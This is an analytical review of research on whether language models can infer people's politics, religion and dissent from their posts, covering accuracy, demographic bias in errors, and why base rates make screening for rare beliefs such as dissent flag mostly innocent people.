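Politicians are easier to classify than private citizens because showing which side they are on is part of their job. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tried to disguise 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties by replacing the names of leaders, parties and campaigns with placeholders. Even so, a simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as ones that at least one of the three leaders could not plausibly have written, typically because the writer spoke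 for the government or attacked a rival camp. The rule missed more such posts than it caught.

Private citizens leave fewer of these clues. For each of their American groups, Cohen and Ruths picked out the quarter of hashtags that best separated the parties. Those hashtags appeared in 44% of politicians' tweets and 24% of tweets by ordinary users who had declared no party. The lower figure is about what one would expect if the ordinary users had no preference for those hashtags.

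High scores on politicians therefore do not carry over to voters. Nobody seems to have repeated the Lee study, which used everyday texts by private users, in a country with many parties. A proper test would recruit people who had reported their vote in a survey and agreed to share their posts, and it would let the model name any party or none.

### Supporters and opponents of the government in Iran

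Omidi Shayegan, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) came closer to studying people who oppose their rulers in *An Evaluation of Language Models for Hyper-partisan Ideology Detection in Persian Twitter*. Between October 2022 and January 2023, during the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in police custody, they collected 231 million tweets by 3.9 million users. They ranked the users by how often others had retweeted them, then searched their profile bios for political keywords. From this they chose 1,000 accounts and read every bio.

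The researchers had no party labels to use for Iran. The main division there is between supporters and opponents of the Islamic Republic, and the opponents include monarchists, secularists, reformists, and activists for women's and Kurdish rights, whose views overlap and shift. The researchers therefore kept only two camps whose members openly identify themselves, "pro-government" and "pro-monarchy", the latter for people who want the Pahlavi dynasty back. They labelled everyone else "others". They also expected language models to do worse in Persian than in English, and wanted to avoid mislabelling people. They discarded about a tenth of the users because their bios made the task too easy, which left 909, half of them for testing.

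The table gives weighted F1 scores, which average the scores for the three classes in proportion to class size. Random guessing would score about 0.33. GPT-3.5 worked from instructions alone. The researchers trained two small models on 363 of the labelled users, ParsBERT in Persian and RoBERTa in English translation.

| What the model read | GPT-3.5 | ParsBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
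| Bio and 20 tweets | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 20 tweets | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

GPT-3.5 could recognise a declaration in a bio but did much worse on tweets, and adding tweets to the bio lowered its score. These were 20 tweets containing each user's favourite hashtags. With the 20 most recent tweets instead, GPT-3.5 scored 0.45. GPT-4 scored 0.83 on bios, but the researchers didn't run the other tests on it because of the cost.

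The trained models' results look more threatening, since any interior ministry could obtain 363 labelled accounts, but much of the text these models classified openly declared political views. The example tweets include the slogans "Long live the king" and "I am at your service, Khamenei", the latter addressed to Iran's then supreme leader.

The "others" class is a bigger obstacle to using the result as evidence about dissent. It includes people the government would certainly count as opponents, and one of its example tweets condemns the authorities for bloodshed and for imprisoning children. Monarchists are opponents too, so neither the labels nor the scores separate opponents from neutral people. GPT-3.5's score on bios and tweets fell from 0.67 to 0.60 when the prompt specified that "others" included secularists, reformists and activists. The users in this class also came from the same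 keyword search for monarchist and government terms, so they are not a fair sample of Iran's other opposition movements.

### Does the language of the text matter?

Translating Persian text into English helped the weaker models. On bios, Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, scored 0.42 on the original text and 0.71 on the translation, and GPT-3.5 rose from 0.72 to 0.77. GPT-4 barely changed, scoring 0.83 on the originals and 0.82 or 0.84 on the translations, depending on which model translated them.

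In two studies of European languages, by contrast, language models did better on original text than on translations. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), which used them to extract politicians' attitudes to one another, reports significantly better results from original speeches than from machine translations, even in Hungarian. In *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025), GPT-4o rated the sentiment of politicians' tweets with an F1 score of 0.696 in Swedish and 0.575 in English translation. Both papers measure attitudes expressed in a text, not the writer's political alignment.

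Translation probably helps when a model knows the language badly and hurts when it knows it well, because some of the tone and allusion gets lost. If so, the language barrier has been shrinking with each generation of models, at least for languages with plenty of text online. Translation can also remove important words. Omidi Shayegan and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 refused to translate offensive language, which may have left the English-language classifier with less evidence. Models also need to know local politics, and GPT-3.5 misread familiar Iranian symbols and mottos. RoBERTa struggled with sarcasm.

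### Religion

A post about going to Friday prayers states a religious practice outright, so there is little left to infer. Most published scores for inferring religion are calculated on a mix of such posts and ones that never mention the writer's faith, and the posts that openly mention religious practice probably account for most of the success.

In *U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter*, Chen, Weber and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2014) collected data on 250,840 American users, most of whom had declared a faith or atheism in their bios. For each group, they trained a classifier to distinguish its members from users who had declared neither, using only the words in their tweets. To make the results comparable, they cut every group to 204 users, the size of the smallest group, Hindus, and matched it with 204 undeclared users. Because the two sides were equal in size, the published precision and recall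 can be converted into approximate counts of people.

| Declared group | F1 | Found, per 100 members | Flagged, per 100 undeclared users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 0.77 | 79 | 27 |
| Jewish | 0.72 | 75 | 33 |
| Christian | 0.72 | 73 | 28 |
| Buddhist | 0.70 | 74 | 37 |
| Muslim | 0.69 | 65 | 25 |
| Hindu | 0.66 | 65 | 33 |

A classifier that flags a quarter or more of the people who never mentioned a faith is a poor way to find believers. The last column is hard to interpret for Christians, because most American Christians don't mention their religion in a Twitter bio. The undeclared group must have included many of them, so the classifier was separating people who advertise their Christianity from people who don't. This matters much less for the small faiths, where nearly all of the flagged people would be errors.

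The words that distinguished believers were mostly religious, such as "Jesus", "gospel" and "worship" for Christians. Atheists were distinguished by "science" and "evolution", but also by "religion" and "Bible". Chen and colleagues warn that their sample leans towards the very religious. The accounts people followed predicted their beliefs better than what they wrote did, with an average F1 of 0.77 against 0.71, and the difference was largest for Muslims.

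Even the declarations were sometimes unreliable. When the researchers checked 200 bios from each group by hand, the label was right for 91% overall but for only 78% of the bios labeled Jewish. Most of the errors were bios expressing hostility to Jews. Another was a Christian joke about Jesus, "my boss is a Jewish Carpenter".

In *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*, Cutler and Kulis (2018) predicted religion from the status updates of 8,388 people whose religion was on record. With five possible answers, their model was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 48.8% for always choosing the most common answer. When they reduced the question to religious or not religious, the model was right 78.0% of the time, again only about five points better than always choosing the most common answer. The same method beat that baseline by about 12 points when distinguishing liberals from conservatives,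 and Cutler and Kulis concluded that religion is harder to infer from statuses than politics.

Their model also partly used gender as a proxy for belief. The word that best separated agnostics from atheists was "boyfriend", and the model misclassified 34 of 50 atheist women as agnostic.

Both studies counted words. A modern language model would probably do better, but it is unclear by how much, because recent papers on attribute inference make claims about religion but report hardly any scores. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists religion among the traits that a model can infer from text. In its worked example, someone posts a complaint about a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, the sunset prayer. The paper uses the place names and the price of tea and snacks to conclude that the writer is in Qatar, and draws no conclusion about faith. This is sensible, since people of any religion may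 tell the time by the call to prayer in a Muslim country.

*GraphProfiler* reached 86.7% on a benchmark of synthetic posts covering eight attributes, and 84.6% on a second dataset, PANDORA. These high figures can mislead, because the attributes it gives as examples are age, income and occupation, and a pooled score doesn't show how accurate the inferences are for religion.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, predicted religion in South Asia from personal names alone, and report very high accuracy when they added the name of a parent or spouse. Their model had learned the linguistic origins of names, so it identifies the community a person was probably born into and would still classify an atheist with a Muslim name as Muslim. That may be enough for a government that persecutes a community, but it isn't evidence that anyone can infer a person's faith from their writing.

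A valid test would start with people who had stated their religion in a confidential survey, including converts and people who have left a faith. Researchers would score posts that mention worship, scripture or holidays separately from the rest, and publish the false positive rate for each faith. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a current model.

### Dissent

In a democracy, party membership publicly identifies opposition politicians. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) labels each speech in several countries' parliaments by whether the speaker's party was in government or opposition, and describes deciding between the two as mostly straightforward. Where opposition is dangerous, every usual source of ground truth about who opposes the government has a serious flaw.

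People who declare their dissent are mostly those who can do so at less risk, such as exiles and holders of anonymous accounts, and they may write quite differently from people who hide it. Surveys are unreliable when respondents fear that the state will see their answers. Human annotators can judge only what they understand, and dissidents have good reason to hide their meaning from outsiders. Police and court records show whom the state punished, so they include innocent people and leave out dissidents who weren't caught. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) add that Chinese local officials have strong incentives to manipulate their figures because Beijing judges them on how well they maintain stability. A classifier trained on manipulated records would learn to reproduce the manipulation.

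The categories also depend on who defines them. Omidi Shayegan and colleagues describe two other attempts to divide Persian Twitter. Azadi and Mesgaran (2021) sorted users into pro-regime, dissident and neutral, while Khorramrouz and colleagues (2023) used the categories state-aligned and pro-protest. A reformist who wants the Islamic Republic to survive but disliked its response to the protests could be classified differently under the two schemes. The Iranian state might apply its own definition and change it the following month, so a classifier that was accurate under the old definition could become inaccurate even if what people wrote stayed the same.

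Much supposed detection of dissent only detects the topic of a post. If police fired on a march, one resident might ask online which streets were closed, another might blame foreign agents for the violence, a third might post a picture of a candle, and a fourth might sarcastically congratulate the police on their marksmanship. A filter for the city's name or the word "march" could catch the first two, neither of whom has expressed dissent, and miss the candle. A program that doesn't understand sarcasm would classify the fourth post as praise.

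The Persian tweets have the same problem. The researchers collected them by protest-related hashtags, and the 3.9 million users they found included committed supporters of the government. In one tweet about the unrest, a supporter sided with the state and mourned a student whom "street thugs" had allegedly stabbed to death. A list of people who mentioned the protests would therefore have included government supporters.

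A model can just as easily make the opposite error and miss real dissent. In November 2022, during protests against China's strict Covid rules, people held up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how this signalled dissent without any forbidden text, and report that Chinese citizens also use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. Before that month, a photograph of a blank sheet, or the word "paper" in a caption, had little political meaning. A language model can learn a code once people have discussed it widely enough for it to appear in the model's training data or instructions, but by then dissidents may be using another.

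The guesses could still be useful to a government. A model can find people who criticise officials openly, and the results for politicians and declared partisans suggest that it would do so well. No one has measured whether it can find people who conceal their opposition. State-linked operators have asked language models to sort users by loyalty without any published test of how often the answers were wrong.

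A valid test is possible, though difficult. Researchers could recruit people who have left a repressive country, ask them in confidence what they thought of the government while they lived there, and collect, with their consent, the posts they wrote at the time. They would also need to include loyal and indifferent emigrants, particularly those who posted about sensitive events without expressing opposition, because a crude system is most likely to mislabel these people as dissidents. The researchers would need to fix one definition of dissent in advance, separate open criticism from concealed criticism, and test the model on posts written after its training ended. Emigrants differ from people who stayed, so the test would still give only an approximate error rate.

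Anyone who built a dataset of hidden dissent would also have built a list of dissidents, with examples of how they hide. Omidi Shayegan and colleagues withheld their labelled accounts to protect users' privacy and comply with Twitter's rules, even though the accounts' owners had declared their politics in public.

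## Whom do the models misjudge?

Most published scores for belief inference are averages over everyone in a test, but models misjudge some people more often than others. When a text reveals little about its writer's politics, a model tends to guess the views typical of the kind of person who seems to have written it. It therefore nearly always misjudges people whose views are unusual for their group, such as a Black conservative or a left-wing farmer, unless the text makes their politics unmistakable.

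### How a guess becomes a stereotype

In a hypothetical group, 80% of people vote Democratic and 20% vote Republican, so the odds that a member is a Democrat are 4 to 1. If a member writes a post containing a phrase that the group's Republicans use twice as often as its Democrats, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and "Democrat" is still the better guess. A Republican gets the right label only after writing something that Republicans in the group are more than four times as likely to write as Democrats. Always guessing the more likely party produces the fewest mistakes overall, but when the evidence is weak, nearly all of the people mislabeled are Republicans.

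A language model's guesses often look as if it had done this sum, though it does not do so explicitly. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer a writer's traits from 212 questions chosen because they reveal nothing about the writer, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a gender, race, social class, location and level of education nearly every time. Across models, the usual answers were male, White, well-off, urban and highly educated. One model attributed the cruise question to a White person, giving as its reason that White people go on more cruises. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess, and other models guessed far less when instructed to abstain.

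A model can stereotype a user even if it declines to name the user's group when asked. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) compared chats with and without content stereotypical of a group, where the user never claimed to belong to it. When asked directly about the user, the models named the group in no more than 2% of answers. But probes of the models' internal representations found that the stereotypes had shifted how the models represented the user.

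Neither study could count wrong guesses about real people. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues could in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), because they had 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey by the polling firm YouGov. In a side test, they gave models the text of single posts and asked about nine traits of the author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about race for 79% of the posts it answered, but 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have done as well. Claude recognised 96% of the White authors, 22% of the Hispanic authors, 17% of the Black authors and at most 3% of each remaining category. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to guess for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the trait.

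Claude did little better on politics. It placed 35% of authors correctly on a five-step scale from left to right, while always answering "center" would have been right for 31%. For party, religiosity and four other traits, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Lee and colleagues got much better results with GPT-4o, partly because their task was easier. Here, the posts averaged 92 characters, the authors were mostly ordinary users with a median of 133 followers, and "independent" was a possible answer for party. The panel was older and more centrist than Twitter's users as a whole, but it was closer to the general public than a sample of declared partisans.

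### The same accuracy, different errors

Suppose that a program looks for Republicans among 100 rural writers and 100 city writers. The figures are invented.

| | Rural writers | City writers |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 80 | 20 |
| Republicans correctly flagged | 78 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 20 | 80 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 18 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 90% | 2.5% |

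The program is right about 80 of the 100 people in each group. In the countryside, it calls almost everyone a Republican, including 18 of the 20 people who aren't. In the city, it calls almost no one a Republican and misses 18 of the 20 who are. A program that ignored the texts and guessed from location alone would also be right 80% of the time.

If the researchers pooled the two groups, they would report an accuracy of 80%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, but the last two figures would be wrong for both groups. A rural Democrat who read the report would think their risk of being mislabeled was one in five, when it was nine in ten.

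### People who write little

The best results in the partisan study come from people who post a lot. Lee and colleagues collected about 97 comments per Reddit user, so GPT-4o's user-level score of 0.799 doesn't indicate how accurate it is for someone with five comments.

Some operators will start with only an account name. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, posted in July 2025, tested whether models that could search the web could infer an X user's gender, age group, social class and political orientation from a username. The larger of its two samples came from a 2018 survey of people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Of the 1,901 people with usable Twitter names, 43% lived in Britain and 18% in the United States, and 1,384 still had an active account under the same name.

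GPT-4o correctly identified the political orientation of 59% of these accounts, and o3 of 42%. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the username with a link to the same profile, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 34%.

The three answers also covered unequal parts of the political scale. Participants placed themselves on a five-step scale, and the researchers merged the three middle steps, from "somewhat liberal" to "somewhat conservative", into "moderate". If most participants chose one of those steps, a program that always answered "moderate" could have matched or beaten GPT-4o. The researchers merged the middle steps for social class in the same way, which may help explain why GPT-4o scored 88% on it.

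For a more controlled test, the researchers created 48 fake X accounts, one for each combination of two genders, four age groups, three social classes and two political orientations. GPT-4o wrote 30 tweets for each persona, on topics such as protests and oat milk for liberals and church and the flag for conservatives. Every account was to have a biography, a profile picture or both, and half were to follow 25 well-known accounts that matched their politics. Research assistants posted the tweets over 15 days with the accounts set to private, then made the accounts public for 24 hours and prompted the models. X suspended 21 accounts, mostly after they became public, and the researchers analysed the other 27.

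Although the tweets were full of political stereotypes, the models did no better than chance at telling liberals from conservatives. GPT-4o was right 48% of the time, and o3 and a small open-weight Llama model were each right 52% of the time. The Llama model did not classify any conservative account correctly and never labelled an account as female.

The models answered just as readily about the suspended accounts, for which they could see only a name and a picture. Their accuracy on gender and politics was about the same as for the live accounts, so the researchers concluded that the models rely on names and pictures. That conclusion is convincing for gender, which GPT-4o and o3 guessed correctly 93% of the time on the live accounts. For politics, the models did no better than chance on the live accounts either, so the comparison can't show what they relied on. A fourth model, Mistral, also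 gave answers, but when asked to explain one, it replied that it couldn't access Twitter accounts.

The study's finding of gender and political bias comes from the 27 live accounts. GPT-4o and o3 were less accurate about the age and class of female personas. GPT-4o was also less accurate about the politics of conservatives, and o3 about those of liberals. None of these differences was statistically significant. They largely disappeared among the survey participants, whose accounts were older and more active, so the researchers suggest that the models may be biased against accounts with little activity.

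That is plausible, since a model with little to read must rely on something else. But the two samples differ in many ways besides activity, most obviously in that one consists of fictional people. A better test would show a model five posts by a real person, then fifty, and compare the errors for each group. Some bias also remained in the survey sample, where o3 recognised men's gender more accurately than women's, and GPT-4o was significantly worse at classifying conservatives than liberals or moderates.

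### Centrists and independents

Most voters do not fit neatly into one of two camps. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites political psychology research that found ideologically consistent views in fewer than 20% of voters, and describes most of the rest as moderates. In the YouGov panel that Pagan and colleagues used, 31% placed themselves in the centre, and 34% called themselves independents or chose "other" when asked about party. Many independents lean towards one party when they vote, so a guess that assigns them to a party may still be of some use to a campaign, but it overstates how attached they are to that party.

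Combining a model's guesses by the maximum-confidence method, which uses only those with the highest confidence ratings, can make the problem worse. Someone who opposes gun control and supports abortion rights might write one angry post about each, along with 80 posts about football and cooking. The method ignores the 80 and assigns a party based on the angry post with the higher rating, so the same person could be labeled a Republican one month and a Democrat the next.

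A prompt with a centre option, such as the one in *Polarization by Default* (2026), helps centrists only if the model chooses that option. Claude scored 35% on the YouGov panel in a test that had a centre category.

### Writers who do not fit the pattern

Models' stereotypes can exaggerate the real differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared people's answers to social surveys with the answers models gave when simulating those people. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models. These models predicted opinions from politics, whereas belief inference usually predicts politics from opinions. If the exaggeration carries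 over, a model would treat one traditional remark about marriage as near proof of conservatism.

An October 2026 experiment shows that models can misjudge a writer who breaks the pattern. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The boy wrote formally and cautiously, calling happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations", while the 45-year-old joked about season tickets for ice hockey.

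Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23% and 35% (random matching would give 33%), but their average confidence was between 73 and 88. DeepSeek V4 attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials. When the models had to estimate ages without a list of authors, even Claude Fable 5 came within three years of the boy's age, or named a range that included it, only 26% of the time. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider that people adapt their writing to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points but had no detectable effect on the three weakest.

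The experiment used three texts selected because they run against expectations, so it can't show how common such errors are. It tested guesses about age, which is easier to verify than belief. The confidence ratings are worrying for belief inference, because in five of the six models they were either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Methods that keep only a model's surest guesses work on average for partisans who write like their party, but for someone who writes like the other side, they could select the model's most confident mistakes.

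Authorship attribution, the task of deciding which of several known people wrote an anonymous text, can also wrongly implicate people who resemble the true author. *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss and Overdorf, 2025) checked it for bias by gender, age and native language and found none when the true author was among the candidates. When the true author was missing, so that any answer had to be wrong, the program tended to pick someone who shared the author's demographic traits. If the writer of an anonymous political post was not among the suspects, the program would therefore tend to implicate innocent people of the writer's age, gender or native language.

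### Dialect and names

African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, which many but not all Black Americans speak. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both African American and Standard American English, with the same meaning, and had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models labeled the speaker as educated 69 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. They labeled those versions angry 15 points more often and toxic 9 points more often. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a smaller test with three models, found that some of them also inferred a working-class background and limited schooling from the dialect.

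None of these questions was about politics, but an operator looking for hostility to a government would probably ask a model about anger or threats. The model could then rate the same complaint as more hostile in one dialect than in the other. Törnberg inserted the dialect features systematically, whereas everyday writing usually mixes dialect with standard English, so the gaps there may be smaller.

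Names had a much weaker effect. Törnberg put names typical of different ethnic groups into otherwise identical biographies. Of the 19 models, 18 rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was only 1.2 percentage points. The models rated people with Arab names 2.4 points less warm and 1.9 points more emotional. This is the closest any of these audits comes to testing for bias against Muslims, but it is a weak test because many Arab Americans are Christian.

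The one audit of dialect in political text found much less bias. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, asked five models whether tweets were for or against Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders. They used equal numbers of tweets in African American and standard English, with the same share of favourable tweets in each. They then compared how often the models correctly identified favourable tweets in each dialect, and did the same for hostile tweets. The differences were small, though the models showed some tendency to link African American English with opposition to Trump. In debate posts, the models also tended to link simple writing with support for marijuana.

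The models in that audit were old, with the newest from 2024, and a program, not the writers, had identified the dialect. Still, the contrast with Törnberg's results makes sense. A tweet that attacks Trump is direct evidence of its author's politics, so the model can rely less on a stereotype, whereas nothing in a short message shows whether its author finished school. If this explanation is right, dialect should distort guesses about unstated politics more than it distorts stance detection, and a Black supporter of Trump who posts about basketball would be at particular risk of being misjudged. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

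### Men and women, old and young

Research on personality gives the clearest account of how errors can differ between men and women. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024, first released in 2023), Peters and Matz studied 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each person's latest 200 status updates, 20 at a time, and rated five traits from 1 to 5. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the questionnaire scores. Accuracy improved with more updates, but the models reached much of their final accuracy with the first 20.

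In their questionnaires, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions. The models also rated women higher on agreeableness, but they rated them higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion too, and their ratings showed no difference in neuroticism. Both models made larger errors about men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while GPT-4 made larger errors about women on extraversion. GPT-3.5 was less accurate about older people on two traits and more accurate on one, but GPT-4 showed no such differences.

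Within each gender, however, the ratings correlated with the questionnaires about equally well. The models ranked men against other men as well as they ranked women against women, but they rated one group too high or too low as a whole. Suppose a program used to search for dissent scored hostility to the government from 0 to 1 and ranked both sexes equally well, but gave every man 0.1 too much. If the police investigated everyone above 0.7, they would investigate men whose correct score was just over 0.6 but not women with the same score. An operator could correct the shift only with accurate labels for a sample of each group.

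### Left and right

There is little evidence on which side models misjudge more, and it is mixed. The strongest finding is that GPT-4o did poorly on conservatives in the username study, but that study counted only people who called themselves strongly conservative, and few of its participants were American. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) examined a related task, comparing the social contacts that models invented for survey respondents with the contacts the respondents reported. The models mostly gave people too few Republican contacts, but they gave some groups too many Democratic contacts and others too few.

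Lee and colleagues' macro F1 scores average the two parties, so they don't show which party the models misjudge more. The answer probably also depends on the setting. In the YouGov panel, 44% of the authors were Democrats and 22% were Republicans. A model that defaults to "Democrat" when a text contains no clues would misjudge many Republicans there, but on a hunting forum it would mislabel most members.

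### Groups that nobody has measured

No published audit appears to break down a language model's false positive rate for guesses about party, religion or dissent by the writer's race, dialect or faith. There also appear to be no separate rates for people who write English as a second language, converts, or people who have left a religion. The audit of neutral questions left out non-binary people, since it counted only "male" and "female" as guesses about gender, and it counted only "Black" and "White" as guesses about race.

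*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a design in which researchers group survey respondents by self-reported race or ethnicity and compare the vote a model predicted for each person with the vote that person reported. Researchers could fill the gap by applying this simple method to guesses made from posts.

The main obstacle to such an audit is the small number of people in some groups. The YouGov panel has the necessary survey answers, but only 86 of its 1,000 authors are Black and 17 are Asian. If one in ten of the Black authors were Republican, there would be about nine of them, and a single wrong guess would change their error rate by 11 percentage points. An audit would need to recruit several hundred Black Republicans to calculate a useful error rate for them.

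## What happens when the beliefs being sought are rare?

In the partisan study by Lee and colleagues, about half of the users were Republicans and half Democrats, so a model that classified about four in five users correctly was also right about roughly four in five of the people it called Republicans. This no longer holds when the group being sought is rare. If a government screens a whole population for a small number of dissidents, most of the people it flags will not be dissidents, even if the system is fairly accurate.

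### How many flags are right?

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who hold the belief. It depends on sensitivity (the share of believers the system flags), specificity (the share of everyone else it does not flag) and the base rate (the share of the population who hold the belief).

Suppose a state screens one million people, 1% of whom are dissidents, using a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8.

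| | Dissidents | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 198,000 | 206,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 792,000 | 794,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 206,000 flags are right, or 3.9%. If *b* is the base rate, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

The first term counts the dissidents the system flags, and the second counts the other people it flags. The second term is much larger because there are 99 other people for every dissident. Raising sensitivity to 1.0 would find the last 2,000 dissidents but would raise the positive predictive value only to 4.8%. Raising specificity to 0.99 instead would cut the wrong flags from 198,000 to 9,900 and raise the positive predictive value to about 45%.

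These inputs are illustrative, because there are no trustworthy error rates for detecting dissent and the 1% is an assumption. GPT-4o's best user-level score on general topics, a macro F1 of 0.799, can't supply the 0.8, because systems with very different error rates can have about the same macro F1. In a test with equal numbers of believers and others, a system that flags 95% of believers and 35% of others scores about 0.80, and so does one that flags 65% of believers and 5% of others. Among the million people, the first would wrongly flag 346,500 and the second 49,500.

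The closest measured case is a 2014 classifier for American Muslims on Twitter, which found about 65 of every 100 declared Muslims and flagged about 25 of every 100 undeclared users. If 1% of a million users were Muslim, and the classifier did equally well on those who never mentioned their faith, it would correctly flag 6,500 people and wrongly flag 247,500. Only 2.6% of the people it flagged would be Muslim. A current model would probably do better.

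The base rate matters as much as the quality of the system. The table keeps sensitivity at 0.8.

| Share of people who hold the belief | Flags that are right, specificity 0.8 | Flags that are right, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 90% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |

Terrorism researchers have long made this argument about much smaller groups. Sageman (2021) puts the number of new violent jihadists in Western countries at about 3 per 100 million people per year. In a population of that size, even a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 would wrongly flag about a million people to find those three. Dissidents are far less rare, so the same system would be wrong about a smaller share of the people it flagged.

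A government can also change the base rate by changing what it is looking for. The Wall Street Journal noted in an article about surveillance for terrorists that the ratio of false to true positives depends on how one defines a terrorist. The same is true of dissent. If officials widen the term from organised opposition to any complaint about the government, 20% of the population might qualify, and half of the flags would then count as correct with a specificity of only 0.8. The system would look much more accurate without being any better at inferring beliefs.

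### Screening people twice

One remedy is to check the flagged people again. If the second check also had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would again flag 6,400 of the 8,000 dissidents and 39,600 of the 198,000 others. About 14% of the people still flagged would be dissidents. Further independent checks would raise that share.

| Checks passed | Dissidents still flagged | Others still flagged | Flags that are right |
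|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 198,000 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 6,400 | 39,600 | 14% |
| 3 | 5,120 | 7,920 | 39% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1,584 | 72% |

The table assumes that the checks are independent. If they were, four mediocre checks would make a respectable system, though it would miss 59% of the dissidents. But two checks that read the same text are unlikely to be independent. A sarcastic post that fools one model will often fool another that learned from similar data, and it may fool a tired analyst too. Running the same model twice with a reworded prompt makes the checks even less independent. In the extreme case, the second check repeats all of the first one's answers, and the positive predictive value stays at 3.9%. If the second check kept 95% of the dissidents flagged by the first and wrongly kept 60% of the others, the figure would rise only to 6%.

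No study seems to have measured how much two models' errors about belief overlap. There is a hint that they may overlap in the filtered Reddit test, where GPT-4o's errors about the same person were clearly not independent, even across texts on different subjects.

Counting suspicious posts can also flag innocent people by chance. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator, and so matches five on average. In a city of a million, about 226 innocent people would reach the threshold by chance. The number is this high because any 15 of the 1,000 indicators will do. The probability of an innocent person matching 15 indicators named in advance is only about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>.

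Pollanen's model also applies to posts. Suppose a language model misreads 0.5% of harmless posts as hostile to the government, and the police flag anyone with at least 15 posts labeled hostile. Among a million harmless people with 1,000 posts each, they would wrongly flag about 226. Among a million with 2,000 posts each, they would wrongly flag about 83,000, because each person would have ten misread posts on average. People would look like dissidents just because they write a lot. An operator could fix this by using the share of posts labeled hostile instead of the number.

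Misreadings that come in clusters are harder to fix. The calculation treats each match as a separate coincidence, but Pollanen shows that correlated indicators behave like a smaller number of independent ones. For example, a model that mistakes one person's dry humour for anger may be making the same mistake in all 15 posts it labels hostile.

A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as private messages, travel records, informants or police interviews. This evidence is also more intrusive, and in the example the state would gather it on 198,000 people who had not done what the state was looking for.

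### Acting only on the surest guesses

An operator could instead flag only people the model classifies with high confidence. If a strict cutoff catches 10% of the dissidents and 0.1% of everyone else, the system finds 1,000 dissidents and wrongly flags 990 other people. About half of the people it flags are dissidents.

If only 1% of people hold a belief, a system would need to be right in 99% of its flags in a test where half the people hold it, just for half of its flags to be right in practice. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's most confident guesses about single texts by partisans scored above 0.8, which is encouraging for sorting partisans but far too low for finding dissidents. The study's maximum-confidence method also assigned a party to every user, even when the model's most confident guess about any of their texts was weak. To flag fewer people, an operator would need to set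 a fixed confidence cutoff.

The operator must also know how often non-dissidents pass that cutoff. A test on 1,000 known non-dissidents would produce one error on average if the true rate were 0.1%. If the rate were 0.3%, only a quarter of the flags would be right, but the same test would still produce one error or none about a fifth of the time. Measuring such a small rate takes many thousands of reliable labels from the population in question, which a repressive state lacks.

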